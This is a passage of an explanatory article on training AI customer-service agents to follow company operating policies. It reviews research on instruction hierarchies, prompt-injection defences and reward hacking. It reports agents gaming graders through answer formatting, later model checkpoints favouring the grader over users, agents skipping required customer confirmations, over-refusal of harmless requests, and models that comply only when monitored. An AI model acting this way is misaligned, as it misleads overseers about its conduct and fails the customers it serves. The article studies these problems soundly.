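Raj and colleagues link the split to a habit of making one tool call at a time. On tasks that required several calls in the same message, the language-trained version usually made only one, and its score fell nearly to zero. When it had another turn, it supplied the missing call in 95 of 96 cases, so it still had the skill. Making one call at a time suits telecom support, where the customer has to report what a phone shows after each step, but it slows down a programming agent that could run several searches at once.

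This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiment can't confirm it. Both versions practised the same kind of turn-by-turn office work, so that practice alone doesn't explain why they differ. The runs also differed in reward, data and group size, and each was done only once. Training that contained no telecom rules can produce a large gain on a telecom benchmark, and such a gain doesn't necessarily mean that the agent now follows an operating policy more closely.

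An earlier attempt by the same team shows that a model can learn to apply a conditional rule even when its condition isn't met. They trained only on prompts in Indian languages and rewarded answers in the matching script. The model then answered English prompts in Indian scripts too, so the final training mix kept about 10% English prompts. An airline agent trained only on customers like Ben could make the same kind of mistake with Ana.

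### Ranking instructions by their source

Rules differ between companies, but every company needs its agent to rank the operating policy above a customer's demands. Developers can train that ranking directly. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and text from tools last. Their training examples taught a model to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise to behave as if it weren't there.

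After this training, GPT-3.5 became much more resistant to manipulation, including kinds of attack that were not in the training data, but it also began to refuse some harmless requests. Later methods focus on instructions planted in the data a model processes. *StruQ* (2025) uses a format that separates the developer's instructions from that data. *SecAlign* (2025) and its successor *Meta SecAlign* (revised 2026) train models on preference pairs in which the rejected answer obeys a planted instruction.

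For an airline agent, the ranking would determine what to do when Ben asks for an exception that the operating policy forbids. It should carry over to a hotel or a bank, because it ranks instructions by source, regardless of subject. But the agent still has to notice the conflict, which in Ben's case means opening the reservation record.

The ranking also doesn't address omissions. Ana wants her ticket cancelled and the policy allows it, so no instructions conflict, but an agent can follow the hierarchy and still forget that the policy requires her confirmation. Results from Yu's agent, which was trained against successful attacks, showed that resisting manipulation and following rules are separate skills.

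A model that gives tool results the lowest rank may treat a company handbook it retrieves during its work as information rather than as rules to follow. This could help explain why the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* broke rules in internal documents far more often than rules in the user's instruction, although Lee and colleagues didn't test this. A company can reduce the risk by stating in the system prompt which documents are binding.

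### Teaching the reasons behind rules

A model that understands why a rule exists might apply it in cases that its training never covered. Anthropic tested a version of this idea on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself, even though giving advice is quite different from acting.

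Documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to act and why, also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well. By contrast, training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score without improving the results of separate audits. Those audits make it possible to check whether a better score comes with better conduct elsewhere, which most of the τ-bench studies can't do.

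The same company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, gave a less hopeful assessment seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that particular methods carried over to particular tests. Lindsey was making a broad judgement about what usually happens and gave no failure rate, but his remark is a good reason not to assume that the successful cases are typical.

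It is also uncertain how well this approach suits operating rules. Some rules have reasons that extend to new situations. If an agent learns that it must ask for confirmation because a cancellation is hard to undo, it may also ask before deleting a customer's account. Other rules have arbitrary details, such as a time window of 24 hours rather than 48. An agent can't work these out from a general principle, so it has to read them in the rule.

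Knowing the reason for a rule can even encourage an agent to make exceptions. If it knows that the confirmation rule is there to prevent misunderstandings, it might skip confirmation when Ana sounds certain. If it knows that the cancellation window protects revenue, it might waive it for a loyal customer. A company that wants a rule followed without exception would need examples in which the agent follows the rule even though the reason doesn't seem to apply. The Anthropic results concern ethical conduct, so they don't show whether such examples would work for refunds and bookings.

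### Has the agent learned the rule or the grader?

During training, an agent that follows the operating policy can earn the same score as one that does whatever the grader rewards. The two behave differently only where the grader departs from the policy. For example, if the grader checks only the database, the agent that follows the policy still asks Ana to confirm, but the other has no reason to.

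Some of this adaptation needs no knowledge of the grader at all. Ordinary reinforcement can explain why the retail agent trained by Bao and colleagues so often went ahead without the customer's "yes". Raj and colleagues found another simple case in mathematics. Their grader expected the final answer in a box, and training raised the share of boxed answers from 55.2% to 91.6%. Accuracy among the boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%, so almost the whole 34.8-point gain came from using the expected format more often. (They didn't regrade the unboxed answers, so some of those may have been wrong as well as badly formatted.)

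A more troubling possibility is that the agent acts on its beliefs about what its grader wants, and so would follow the operating policy only as long as it believed the grader rewarded this. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose.

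Later versions sided with the grader more often. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency to please the grader, because the versions came from one run and differed in how much training they had received. It doesn't show how strong the tendency is in a released model that has also had safety training, or in a small model after 50 steps on customer service tasks. A similar experiment could teach the airline agent that the grader prefers short conversations while the company wants every customer to confirm, and then test whether the agent keeps asking for confirmation, as it would if it had learned the rule.

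*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical account of why such traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If a developer divides 1,000 rollouts equally among ten businesses, a habit that helps only in the airline can earn reward in 100 rollouts, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in all 1,000.

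Varied training data should favour two strategies that work in every business: reading and following the operating policy, and pleasing the grader. This complicates the case for variety. Which strategy gains more presumably depends on how often they earn different rewards. If graders routinely miss skipped confirmations, pleasing the grader has the advantage. If they catch most violations, the two strategies lead to nearly the same behaviour in training, so the reward does little to favour either.

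Developers can still tell them apart by testing the agent on rules that its training reward ignored. Yu's main results can't distinguish them because the same checker scored the agent in both training and testing. A stricter test would put the agent in a business it hadn't practised in and have people check its conversations for required steps that no program had graded.

Learned adherence may not carry over to work that nobody checks. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding compliance only in monitored episodes can make some models comply only when monitored. This mostly did not happen in control models, which lacked the traits the researchers had implanted in the others.
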